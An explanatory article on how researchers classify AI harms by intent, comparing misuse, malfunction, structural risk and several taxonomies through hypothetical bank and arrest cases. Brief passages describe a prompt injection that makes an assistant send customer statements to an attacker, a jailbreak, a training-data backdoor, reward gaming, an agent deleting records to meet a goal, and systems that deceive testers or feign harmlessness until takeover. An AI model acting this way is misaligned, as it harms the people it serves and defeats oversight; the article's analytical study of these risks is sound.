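# Classifying AI harms by intent: misuse, malfunction and unintended consequences

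## What misuse, malfunction and unintended consequences mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have played a part in fraud, wrongful arrests, car crashes and wrongful cuts to disabled people's care. Researchers, regulators and people who record such events often sort them by intent. Misuse is using an AI system to cause harm, against its developer's intent. A malfunction is harm from a system that errs or departs from its intended behaviour, which some writers call a "failure" or "accident". An unintended consequence is harm that nobody sought from a system that works as specified. People apply these labels both to risks (harm that may happen in future) and to AI incidents (events in which an AI system played a part in harm or near harm).

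Sorting by intent requires knowing whose intent matters. The developer is the person or organisation that built or trained the system, and the deployer put it to use in a real setting. The user operates the deployed system or talks to it. A third-party attacker is an outsider who tampers with the system or plants material for it to read. The person harmed may be one of these people or somebody who never knew the system existed. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of incident records for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that OpenAI builds for an insurance company. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer and the insurer's customers are the users. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT.

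Sources differ on who counts as a deployer. The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit archive of publicly reported harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, by the database's editors Atherton and McGregor (2026), counts anyone who "intentionally used" a system as a deployer, including attackers. This is convenient for filling in a form, but it puts a bank and a criminal who abuses the bank's chatbot in the same category. Hoffmann's separation of deployer from user therefore works better for questions about intent.

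### One bank, three harms

A hypothetical bank buys an assistant from a software company and puts it on its website to answer questions, draft letters and sell products.

A fraudster asks a chatbot for a polite letter about a blocked account. He adds the bank's name and a false return address and posts the letter to several hundred pensioners, some of whom send back their passwords. This is misuse because the fraudster intended the harm and the chatbot worked properly, producing the well-written letter he asked for. Neither the bank nor the software company wanted the harm.

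A customer asks an assistant what an unplanned overdraft costs. The assistant answers $5, but the bank charges $35. She relies on that answer, overdraws four times, and pays $140 instead of the $20 she expected. This is a malfunction. Her reliance affects how the case is recorded, because Atherton and McGregor usually treat a wrong answer that nobody relies on as a product error, not an incident.

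The bank also gives the assistant a sales target for credit. The assistant tries different offers and keeps the ones that sell. The best seller is a loan for customers whose accounts are nearly empty in the last week of the month. Sales beat the target, and a year later many of those customers cannot repay. Their debt is an unintended consequence, because nobody at the bank or the software company wanted it and the assistant did its job.

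In a real case similar to the loan examples, Starbucks deployed a scheduling algorithm that matched shifts to predicted store traffic. According to Hoffmann, it left workers with constantly changing schedules, short notice and weekly hours that varied dramatically. She thinks it unlikely that the company meant to cause hardship, and classifies the case as "integration harm", one of six mechanisms in her scheme. Integration harm occurs when a working system does damage because of the setting it is used in.

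### Two questions, four combinations

In everyday talk, people confuse whether anybody meant the harm with whether the system did what its developer built it to do. They use "accident" both for harm that nobody wanted and for a machine that broke. The misquoted fee is an accident in both senses, but the loans are an accident only in the first, because nobody wanted the debts and nothing broke.

Answering the questions separately gives four combinations.

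| | The system did what its developer built it to do | The system did something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone meant the harm** | The assistant drafts a letter, and a fraudster uses it in a scam | An attacker plants hidden instructions, and the assistant sends him a customer's statements |
| **Nobody meant the harm** | The assistant meets its sales target by selling loans to people who cannot repay | The assistant misstates a fee, and a customer relies on it |

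Suppose an attacker emails a bank a complaint containing hidden text that tells the bank's AI assistant to forward a customer's statements to an outside address. The assistant reads the complaint and obeys. Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which a third party places instructions in material that an AI system reads and then follows. The attacker acted maliciously and the assistant also failed, so a record that allows only one of these categories leaves out part of what happened. Atherton and McGregor describe a similar case, in which someone manipulates a support chatbot into transferring control of an account. They classify it under security, and they treat security, misuse and failure as overlapping ways to view an incident.

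Malice without failure is the simpler case. Atherton and McGregor's example is a scam that uses a deepfake (a realistic synthetic image, video or recording), which can be misuse even if the tool that generated the deepfake worked as designed. Harm by design, a term Hoffmann uses for systems whose developers built them to do harm, belongs in the same cell of the table. One example is the "nudify" apps that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The table therefore shows that someone intended the harm, but not whether it was only the user, as in misuse, or also the developer, as in harm by design.

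People most often overlook cases where a system works but causes harm that nobody intended. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risk, uses "accidental" to describe harm that nobody intended, which does not imply that every component malfunctioned. A system can carry out its task effectively and still produce results its designers wanted to avoid. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a related point from system safety, the engineering discipline that studies how whole systems come to do harm. It says that reliability is related to safety but is not the same thing. For example, an assistant that sells bad loans without making any errors is very reliable, but it still harms borrowers.

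A case can change cells without any change in the facts if the standard changes. Suppose the software company had trained the assistant to refuse to write letters in the bank's name, and the fraudster persuaded it to write one anyway. That would be a jailbreak, input by which a user gets a model to act against its safeguards. His intent would be the same as before, but the assistant would also have failed. The classification of the loans also depends on the standard. The assistant met its written target but went wrong by the standard the bank's managers would have given if anyone had asked them (sell credit, but not to people it will ruin). "What its developer built it to do" can mean the specification or the wish behind it, and a good deal of disagreement about labels depends on which meaning is used.

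Intent can also be hard to classify. If the sales director had seen the repayment figures and kept the target anyway, it would be generous to say that nobody meant the harm. Hoffmann concedes that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm between the innocent and the deliberate cases. Because outsiders seldom see how a company made its decisions, she assumes that harm in borderline cases was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This rule is workable, but it will misclassify some knowing harm as unintentional.

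### Where the split came from

Two publications gave the field most of its vocabulary, one for accidents and one for malice.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about machine learning, in which systems learn from data. It defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design real-world AI systems badly. In an accident, the designer has an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system deployed for that task produces harmful and unexpected results. The paper sorts accidents by where in the process things go wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, or may be able to judge good behaviour but lack the resources to check it often. Even when the objective is right, the system may learn badly from poor data or an inadequate model.

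*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. In both cases the robot does well by its objective, but the paper still calls the result an accident because the robot didn't do what the designer had in mind. "Accident" in this sense therefore covers both the misquoted fee and the bad loans, which is one reason the term was later confused with "malfunction". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the 2016 problems to real deployments, looking for aspects of each case that such frameworks do not adequately address.

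*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) deals with the intentional use of AI for outcomes that are harmful from the victim's point of view, whereas the AI safety literature deals with unintended harms. It defines malicious use "loosely" as all practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". It considers only scenarios in which a person or organisation deploys AI, or compromises somebody else's AI system, to undermine another party's security. Both the fraudster and the person who wrote the hidden instructions fit that description.

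The meaning of "misuse" was not yet settled in 2018. Brundage and colleagues mention "unintentional forms of AI misuse such as algorithmic bias", which would now sound contradictory. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) adopted the 2018 wording, "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", and excluded accidents and incompetent use. Unlike Hoffmann's definition, theirs does not require the user to go against the developer's wishes. A government that persecutes a minority with a recognition system built for that purpose is therefore misusing AI under their definition, whereas Hoffmann's would class this as harm by design. Anderljung and Hazell also admit that "misuse" is a contentious and political concept, since people disagree about which outcomes are harmful, so they keep to cases that large parts of society would condemn.

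Neither founding paper claimed to cover every harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) set aside privacy, security, fairness and economic effects. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) set aside mass unemployment and the dynamics between competitors without malice. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both, which suggests that the papers were meant to complement each other more than compete. Within a year of the second paper, though, people were treating misuse and accidents as a complete list of AI risks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described this split as a prevailing approach in the field, and objected that technology can do great harm when no one misuses it and it behaves as intended. They called the missing category structural risk, which arises from incentives and circumstances.

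Official usage now has a third category. The risk chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, has three parts: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The bank's loans still don't clearly fit any of them. They involved no malice or error, and the Report's first edition used "systemic" to refer to the widespread deployment of general-purpose AI, a description that doesn't fit one bank's sales tool.

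### What people use the classification for

These categories are most useful in practice for choosing a remedy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that thinking in terms of misuse directs attention to a malicious person's motives, incentives or access, while thinking in terms of accidents directs it to an engineer's patience, competence or caution. Anderljung and Hazell's remedies for misuse include checking customers' identities, filtering requests and outputs, making text traceable to the account that produced it, and legal punishment afterwards. None of these would have corrected the overdraft fee. For that, the bank needs to test the assistant's answers against its price list. Such testing would not have stopped the loans. To prevent those, the bank needs to change the sales target or assess beforehand how it would affect customers.

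Remedies also differ in how they affect honest users. A filter strict enough to stop scam letters will probably block honest ones too, because the assistant cannot tell from the request what the writer means to do with the text. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Correcting the fee has no such drawback for honest customers, so a bank that mistakes a malfunction for misuse may restrict its service without fixing the fault.

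A wrong first diagnosis can also suggest the wrong fix. After an Uber self-driving car killed a person in early 2018, commentators blamed its brittle vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. Nobody intended the death, but blaming the vision system was wrong, and improving it would not have fixed the problem.

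People also classify harms to assign responsibility. Hoffmann separates misuse from harm by design largely because the party that intends the harm, and so needs to be stopped, is different in each case. But Atherton and McGregor warn editors that an "implicated" system is not necessarily solely responsible, and that developers, deployers, operators, institutions and users may share responsibility. The fraudster is to blame for the scam, but whether the software company shares the blame depends partly on whether it should have expected that kind of misuse, which European law addresses as "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

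The last use of these terms is counting harms, and the choice of words determines which harms are counted. In the slide deck *AI Incident Database*, on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the presenter considers what to call the things the database collects. The presenter rejects "accidents, failures, malfunctions" because those words would not cover intended harms, and chooses "incidents". The OECD, an intergovernmental body, is similarly broad in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), its groundwork for a common reporting framework, where an incident can follow from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system. Under either approach, the scam letters, the misquoted fee and the leaked statements can all be recorded, and the leaked statements may count twice, once as an attack and once as a failure. The loans are the most likely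 to be missing. Hoffmann points out that an incident database has trouble capturing harm that is not a discrete event, and when debt builds up over a year across thousands of accounts, there is no single day for a reporter to write about.

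## The main classification schemes and where they disagree

The bank's loans are hard to place under either misuse or accident. The best-known schemes since 2019 each have at least one category for roughly that kind of harm, but they differ on what belongs in it. They also differ on where to put an AI system that works against its developer, and on whether a person who trusts a wrong output is a separate cause of the harm.

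A hypothetical wrongful arrest shows how the schemes differ. A detective runs a still of a shoplifter from a shop's camera through a face-recognition system, which compares it with police photographs and returns the closest matches. The top match is a man who was at work on the day of the theft. The detective doesn't check where he was, a judge signs a warrant, and the man spends two nights in a cell, though nobody intended to jail an innocent man. In the AI Incident Database, Hoffmann found at least eleven real incidents of wrongful arrest after faulty face recognition.

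### Structure alongside misuse and accidents

Zwetsloot and Dafoe started from two categories, accidents and misuse, and defined misuse broadly as unethical use of AI. They object that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain. Policymakers then choose remedies at that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for the culprit, and miss chances to intervene earlier.

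They identify a structural risk by imagining that one person had behaved differently. If a less malicious user or a more careful engineer would have made the harm much less likely, the misuse and accident perspectives work well. If the risk would have stayed about the same, the cause probably lies in the incentives and circumstances. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

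Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is Europe's railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies, which contributed to a war that many historians attribute largely to defensive decisions and uncertainty. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but on this account the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. They think AI could have a similar effect if it helped states find each other's nuclear submarines and missiles. A state that feared losing its ability to retaliate might escalate first in a crisis, and the fighting that followed might not involve any AI system.

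They present structure as a perspective to use alongside the other two, so an event can be both an accident and the result of structural causes. The Uber crash was both, and the arrest could be too, depending on facts about the police force. If most of the detective's colleagues would have checked the man's alibi, her carelessness explains a good deal. If every detective there has too many cases and a target for arrests, replacing her would change little. An account of the arrest alone would probably not include enough information to tell.

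### Dividing up the accidents

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, kept a category for malice and split the rest by where the cause lies. They adapted the division from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and they apply it only to catastrophes. Their four sources of risk are:

- **Malicious use**, with an intentional cause: people use AI to do large-scale damage.
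- **AI race**, with an environmental or structural cause: competition pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe systems, although this is in nobody's interest.
- **Organizational risks**, with an accidental cause: accidents arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organisations that develop them.
- **Rogue AIs**, with an internal cause: people lose control of systems more intelligent than they are.

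Hendrycks and colleagues use "accidental" much more narrowly in their 2023 scheme than *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) does. They mean disasters like Chernobyl and the loss of the Challenger space shuttle, and AI equivalents such as a company leaking a dangerous system by mistake or suppressing its staff's concerns. The cleaning robot that switches off its own vision is an accident in the 2016 paper but would come under rogue AIs in the 2023 scheme. It would be a small case of "proxy gaming", in which a system exploits a flawed objective.

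Although malicious use is described as "intentional", Hendrycks and colleagues' discussion of it also covers people who mean no harm. They give the example of a well-meaning research team that openly releases a system with biological research skills because it could save lives, even though somebody else might use it to develop a weapon. They put this recklessness next to malice because one team can create the danger even if every other team would have held back.

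They also describe how the sources of risk combine. For example, a company racing its competitors might cut its spending on information security, and a malicious person might then get hold of one of its AI systems when it leaks. Competition, a careless organisation and a malicious user all contribute to the event. This makes it hard to file the event under a single heading, though it doesn't hinder choosing where to intervene, since each source offers a separate opportunity.

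### When the system works against its developer

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They group risks by features such as which actor, if any, has bad intent. That actor can be the AI system itself, as it can in the rogue AI category of Hendrycks and colleagues. They name four areas:

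- **Misuse:** the user intentionally gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes:** the system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they would.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

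The last definition is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's thought experiment, extended to AI systems. Shah and colleagues say that the four areas are "not a categorization", since they overlap and leave gaps. They chose these areas because each calls for different defences. A developer can guard against bad users by restricting access and monitoring requests. It can guard against a misaligned system by improving its oversight during training and then treating the deployed system like an untrusted employee. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment, deals with mistakes. The plan leaves out mistakes because Shah and colleagues think them much less likely to cause severe harm. It also leaves out structural risks, because these often need new norms or institutions that a developer cannot create alone.

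Defences against one kind of risk may make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably pursues the goals people give it can also help people with terrible goals. They think alignment is possible in principle without increasing this risk, but the conflict is a good reason to classify misalignment and misuse separately.

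The definition of misalignment includes the word "knowingly", but Shah and colleagues do not require the system to know anything in the ordinary sense. They call its behaviour misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict because it is present in the system or its training, even if the system cannot put it into words. An extrinsic reason lies in the surroundings. For example, if an AI system makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but nobody has told it that the user is at a funeral, the joke is a mistake rather than misalignment. Software that rejects loan applicants because part of the model responds to their minority status is misaligned.

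This definition puts a system that schemes against its overseers in the same category as one that learned a prejudice from its data. The pairing is awkward, especially since Shah and colleagues summarise misalignment as the case where "the AI is an adversary". A prejudiced loan model is hardly an adversary, and calling it misaligned shouldn't count as evidence that it intended anything. The definition does have a practical advantage, because engineers can look for misalignment by examining the model, whereas to anticipate mistakes they also need to know about the setting where it will be used.

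The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no separate category for misalignment. Its malfunctions category covers cases where AI systems "fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways". These include invented facts and flawed code, but also loss of control, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Shah and colleagues would class most of the ordinary errors as mistakes and a deliberate escape from control as misalignment. Their division seems better for choosing safeguards, because testing should catch many mistakes, but a misaligned system might behave well only while people are testing it, and the Report describes models that increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

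The Report's other two categories are misuse, where people deliberately use AI to cause harm, and systemic risks, which come from widespread deployment across society and the economy. The systemic risks section covers effects on jobs and human autonomy. The EU AI Act instead uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so a devastating cyberattack carried out with such a model could be a systemic risk under the Act and misuse in the Report. The Report also doesn't apply its own categories strictly, since it discusses manipulation under misuse but says that some of the harms there, such as dependence on AI, occur unintentionally.

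The schemes also differ on harm by design. The Report defines misuse without reference to the developer's intent, and it discusses "nudify" apps under malicious use. Shah and colleagues define misuse as going against the developer's intent, so abuse with an app built for that purpose doesn't qualify. It isn't a structural risk either, because they reserve that term for harm that no human or AI system intends. It therefore falls into one of the gaps they acknowledge. This gap matters little in a company's plan for its own models, but a scheme for sorting every kind of incident needs a category for such harm.

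### Six mechanisms from recorded incidents

Hoffmann built her scheme from past incidents. CSET had earlier developed a framework for analysing AI harm and used it to annotate more than 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The framework centred on the "chain of harm", the series of events between the deployment of an AI system and the harmful outcome. An event counts as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the harm, which would exclude Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scenario of a nuclear war without AI weapons. Hoffmann looked for recurring patterns in these chains and identified six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional.

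| Mechanism | Definition | Who means the harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Harm from systems that developers built for harmful purposes | The developer, and usually the user | An autonomous weapon hits its target |
| AI misuse | Use of a system for harm, against its developer's intentions | The user | Forum users clone celebrities' voices to make hateful recordings |
| Attacks on AI systems | Harm from what a system does, or fails to do, because of a cyberattack | The attacker | In an experiment, researchers make a Tesla veer towards oncoming traffic |
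| AI failures | Harm from errors, malfunctions or bias | Nobody | Software in Arkansas miscalculates disabled people's hours of home care |
| Failures of human oversight | Harm from the failure of a team of people and machines | Nobody | Reviewers accept a voice-recognition system's false accusations of cheating |
| Integration harm | Harm as an unintended consequence of deploying a system in a given setting | Nobody | Gunshot detectors take up so much police time in Chicago that officers answer emergency calls more slowly |

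The first set of incidents was not a random sample, and the database had grown by more than half since work on it began in 2023. Hoffmann therefore sorted a random sample of 200 incidents to check that the mechanisms still applied. She concludes that the six mechanisms cover the pathways to harm in the database. The check supports that claim, but it doesn't show whether another reader would give the same incidents the same labels. She also allows an incident to have several mechanisms, because attackers often tamper with a system to misuse it, and a system built to do harm can malfunction and do more harm than its makers wanted.

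Hoffmann classifies a harm as harm by design if the developer intends it, even when the user shares the aim, and as misuse if only the user or operator intends it. This distinction affects how a government should respond. It can ban a product whose purpose is abuse, but safeguards and limits on access are more appropriate than a ban for a general image generator that a few people abuse.

In this scheme, intentional harm can be legal. Harm by design includes weapons that armies use lawfully against enemy combatants, as well as subtler cases, such as online marketplaces accused of rigging their search results to favour their own products. Shoppers who use the search box do not intend to hurt rival sellers, so the label here depends only on the developer's purpose.

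The evidence often isn't good enough to apply the test. When an abusive image appears online, outsiders may not know whether it came from a general-purpose model or one built for abuse. Hoffmann could not decide between misuse and harm by design in 48 of her 200 randomly selected incidents.

A different uncertainty affects the line between harm by design and integration harm. Hoffmann's admission that intent is a spectrum matters most here. She counts borderline cases as unintentional, so that label sometimes means only that nobody outside the company has seen proof of intent. She keeps two categories because they help identify whom an intervention should target, and suggests that future work could use a finer scale.

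### The arrest under each scheme

None of the schemes classifies the false face match as misuse, because neither the detective nor anyone else wanted to harm an innocent man, but the schemes agree on little else.

| Scheme | What separates the categories | Where the arrest belongs |
|---|---|---|
| The older split between misuse and accidents | Whether someone used AI to do harm or the system behaved in an unintended way | Accident |
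| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Whether a change in one person's behaviour would have greatly reduced the risk | Accident, with structural causes if most detectives in that force would have done the same |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Whether the cause is intentional, environmental, accidental or internal | Organizational risk, by analogy only |
| Shah and colleagues | Which actor, if any, has bad intent, and whether the system "knew" | Misalignment if learned bias produced the match, a mistake if missing information did |
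| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Whether harm comes from deliberate use, the system's behaviour or widespread deployment | Outside its scope; malfunction by analogy |
| Hoffmann | Who means the harm or, if nobody does, how it came about | AI failure, and arguably a failure of human oversight |

Shah and colleagues classify the arrest by why the system chose the wrong man, although the harm to him is the same whatever the reason. If the system confuses dark-skinned men with each other more often because its training photographs included few of them, the cause lies in the training and the arrest is a case of misalignment. If the shoplifter was the man's identical twin, whose photograph the police never had, the false match was a mistake, because the system had no way to identify the twin.

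Hoffmann would probably call both of these AI failures, since she includes bias and ordinary error in one category. Her examples include COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Shah and colleagues would treat the same finding as evidence of misalignment. A count of "failures" under Hoffmann's scheme would therefore measure something different from a count of "mistakes" under theirs.

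The schemes also disagree about the detective's role. The older split doesn't separate it from the accident, whereas Hoffmann has a category for people who should have caught a machine's error. Hoffmann's clearest example is an English test for immigrants to the United Kingdom. The testing company used voice recognition to detect people sitting the test for somebody else, and over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree before the company declared a result invalid. Despite the implausibly high rate, they rejected more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations. Hoffmann thinks the reviewers were probably influenced by automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective than it is.

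She nevertheless files the wrongful arrests under AI failures. Her definitions would also allow the second label, at least for the invented case, because the detective was supposed to check the match. The second label may be more useful, because a police force can require its detectives to check alibis but can't retrain a vendor's model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses automation bias under risks to human autonomy, which it classes as systemic. Depending on the scheme, the detective's trust in the machine is a detail of an accident, a separate mechanism, or an effect of widespread AI use.

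Two of the classifications apply to this case only by analogy. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about catastrophes, so a single wrongful arrest is outside their scope. If it were in scope, the lack of checks would make it an organizational risk, and it would also fit under the AI race if the vendor had skipped tests to beat a competitor to the contract. The Report covers only general-purpose AI, which excludes a face-matching tool. Its 2026 edition also concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, which the 2025 edition addressed. The omission of such arrests reflects this choice of scope and is not evidence that they are rare or unimportant.

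All of this assumes the match was an error. Suppose the vendor sold the system as a source of leads and told the police never to arrest anyone on a match alone. A list of similar faces is then the correct output, and "AI failure" is hard to defend. "Failure of human oversight" fits better, or "integration harm" if the police had built their routine around the tool without leaving time for checks. A single label has to combine what the people wanted, what the system did and how the two interacted. The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository separates some of these by coding each risk's responsible entity, intent and timing independently.

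## Classifying by entity, intent and timing

The MIT scheme grew out of an eight-cell table in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, in which Yampolskiy (2015) asked how an AI system becomes dangerous. A conference workshop published the paper in 2016, and Hendrycks and colleagues later adapted it.

Yampolskiy sorts dangerous systems by what made them dangerous and when. People can make a system dangerous on purpose or by mistake, or the danger can come from the system's environment. He calls these three causes external. The only internal cause is the system modifying itself, which he labels "independently". Each cause can act before or after deployment.

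| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **On purpose** | A programmer, a tester or even a janitor sabotages the software | A hacker flips a sign in the system's objective, and a system meant to cure cancer tries to cause it |
| **By mistake** | Designers leave a bug in the code or give the system a badly chosen goal | A user gives a poorly thought-out command, or the system mishears one |
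| **Environment** | People obtain a complete AI system from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware |
| **Independently** | A system that is improving itself starts to pursue its own goals | A self-improving system pretends to be harmless until it can take over |

Some of these examples are very speculative, because Yampolskiy was mostly thinking about future systems far more capable than those of 2015. He was also arguing that deliberate malevolent design was a more important problem than bad design, which most safety researchers worked on at the time. He admits that most problems fit several cells and that a system can pick up dangerous properties at both stages. He calls the line between the stages "very blurry" for a system that keeps rewriting itself.

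His causes also combine who was responsible with whether they meant the harm, and an investigator might want to keep these apart. "On purpose" covers people who meant harm and "by mistake" covers people who didn't. "Independently" covers AI systems but doesn't specify whether the harm was part of what the system was trying to do.

### From eight cells to three variables

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks that other people have described. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) explain how they built it in *The AI Risk Repository*. In April 2024 they searched for English-language documents that propose a general classification of AI risks, excluding those that dealt with a single industry, kind of risk or tool. The search and early recommendations produced 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that learned from their choices and put the most promising records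 first, and stopped when they no longer found new relevant ones. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43.

Recommendations from experts and the public have since added 31 more documents. The latest batch added nine documents and about 200 risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The current version lists 1,725 risks from 74 documents, in their original wording where possible.

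To sort the risks by cause, Slattery and colleagues started with Yampolskiy's taxonomy because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited. They tried it on samples of the risks and changed what didn't work. First they split his causes into "cause" and "intent". The coders found "cause" too broad, since intent and timing also seemed to be part of a risk's cause, and replaced it with "actor". Next they reduced each variable to three values. An outside reviewer then objected that "actor" confused AI agents with AI tools, just as it would be wrong to call a gun an actor when a person kills with it. In response, they changed "actor" to "entity".

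The result is the causal taxonomy, which has 27 possible combinations instead of Yampolskiy's eight. The quoted definitions below come from the repository's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*

| Variable | Value | Definition | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entity** | Human | "Due to a decision or action made by humans" | 38% |
| | AI | "Due to a decision or action made by an AI system" | 42% |
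| | Other | Some other cause, an interaction between people and AI, or an unclear one | 20% |
| **Intent** | Intentional | "Due to an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" | 35% |
| | Unintentional | "Due to an unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal" | 35% |
| | Other | "Without clearly specifying the intentionality" | 30% |
| **Timing** | Pre-deployment | "Before the AI is deployed" | 13% |
| | Post-deployment | "After the AI model has been trained and deployed" | 62% |
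| | Other | Both stages, or no clear time | 25% |

The shares cover 1,480 risks, or 86% of the total. Most of the remaining entries gave too little information to code or did not describe a risk. One, for example, named regulation without explaining how it would be a risk.

These percentages describe how documents present AI risks, not what causes AI harm. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its writers had presented it and tried not to infer intent that the text didn't state. In their guidance for an early draft of the scheme, a risk that developers "deliberately" design a biased system is intentional, and a risk that incomplete data "may accidentally" bias it is unintentional. A statement that says only that AI may be unfair to some groups could be either. The harm might be the same in each case, with the same applicants denied loans.

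The percentages also depend on which documents are in the collection. When the repository launched, ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported that 51% of risks were attributed to AI and 34% to humans. The gap has since shrunk from 17 points to four. The most likely explanation is that newer documents describe human causes more often, so the change is not evidence that people have started to cause more of the harm. A risk is also counted again each time another document describes it. Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of the documents and risks from several AI systems interacting appear in 7%, but the repository does not measure how likely or severe either is.

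Subject to those limits, the combinations are more informative than the separate shares. The most common, at 18% of risks, is a human intentionally causing harm after deployment. The second, at 14%, is an AI system unintentionally causing harm after deployment. These are roughly what most people mean by misuse and malfunction, but together they make up only about a third of the risks that writers have described.

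### Four cases

Suppose the hypothetical bank from earlier has four more problems.

A contractor preparing training data for the bank's payment filter adds doctored examples so that the filter will approve any payment carrying a certain reference code. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. A year later his friends use the code to empty several accounts. The entity is human, and the intent is intentional because he expected the thefts. Timing depends on what the report of the case describes. If it covers only the tampering with training data, the risk is pre-deployment. If it also covers the thefts, the coder should choose "other", as for any risk that spans both stages. The case is easier to place in Yampolskiy's table, which lists deliberately bad training data under "on purpose", before deployment.

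The bank's loan software learned from past customers, few of whom were recent immigrants, and it now underrates immigrants who would have repaid. Intent is easy to classify, because Slattery and colleagues use bias from incomplete data as an example of an unintentional risk. The entity is harder, because their guidance puts a poor choice of training data under "human" and a system's harmful decisions under "AI". "The bank chose too narrow a sample" and "the software turns away good borrowers" would therefore get different codes, although both are true. Writers evidently prefer the second kind of sentence, since 71% of the repository's discrimination risks come under AI and only 13% under humans. The timing also depends on the wording, because the bank chose the sample before deployment and the software turns people away after it.

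A fraudster uses a commercial voice-cloning tool to imitate a customer's daughter, then phones the customer and asks for money. This risk is human, intentional and post-deployment. It counts as post-deployment because the tool is already on sale, and Slattery and colleagues treat a product as deployed when end users, not only developers, are using it. Such cases are among the simplest to code, and writers mostly describe them this way. Of the repository's fraud and manipulation risks, 77% are both human and intentional, and 94% are post-deployment.

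If the developer had built the tool for fraudsters, the scam would still get the same three codes, because "Human" covers the developer, the deployer, the user and an outside attacker. The scheme therefore can't distinguish misuse from harm by design.

Finally, the bank asks an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions with little human direction, to remove duplicate customer records, and it also deletes several thousand originals. The timing is post-deployment, and the entity is most naturally AI, because the agent chose what to delete. If the agent simply matched names badly, the loss was unexpected and counts as unintentional. If the bank had instead asked it to reduce the number of error reports, and it deleted the records that kept producing errors, deletion would be an expected step towards the agent's goal. That points to "AI, intentional", even though nobody at the bank wanted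 the records deleted. A writer could also blame the employee who let the agent delete records without a backup, which would make the same event human and unintentional.

### One cause and one moment

Much of this instability comes from allowing only one entity per risk. For the email with hidden instructions, choosing "human" leaves out the assistant's failure, while choosing "other" groups a well-understood case with descriptions too vague to classify. The first draft of the scheme had separate values for "both" and "unclear". Merging them made coding simpler, but mixed cases are now hard to find. About 8% of the coded risks are "other" on all three variables.

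Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from people and AI systems interacting, and that assigning each risk to one or the other is a simplification. They also note that the documents they collected rarely discuss such interactions explicitly, so a separate category for interactions might have had few entries from this collection. People coding real events often have these details, which gives them less reason to accept the simplification.

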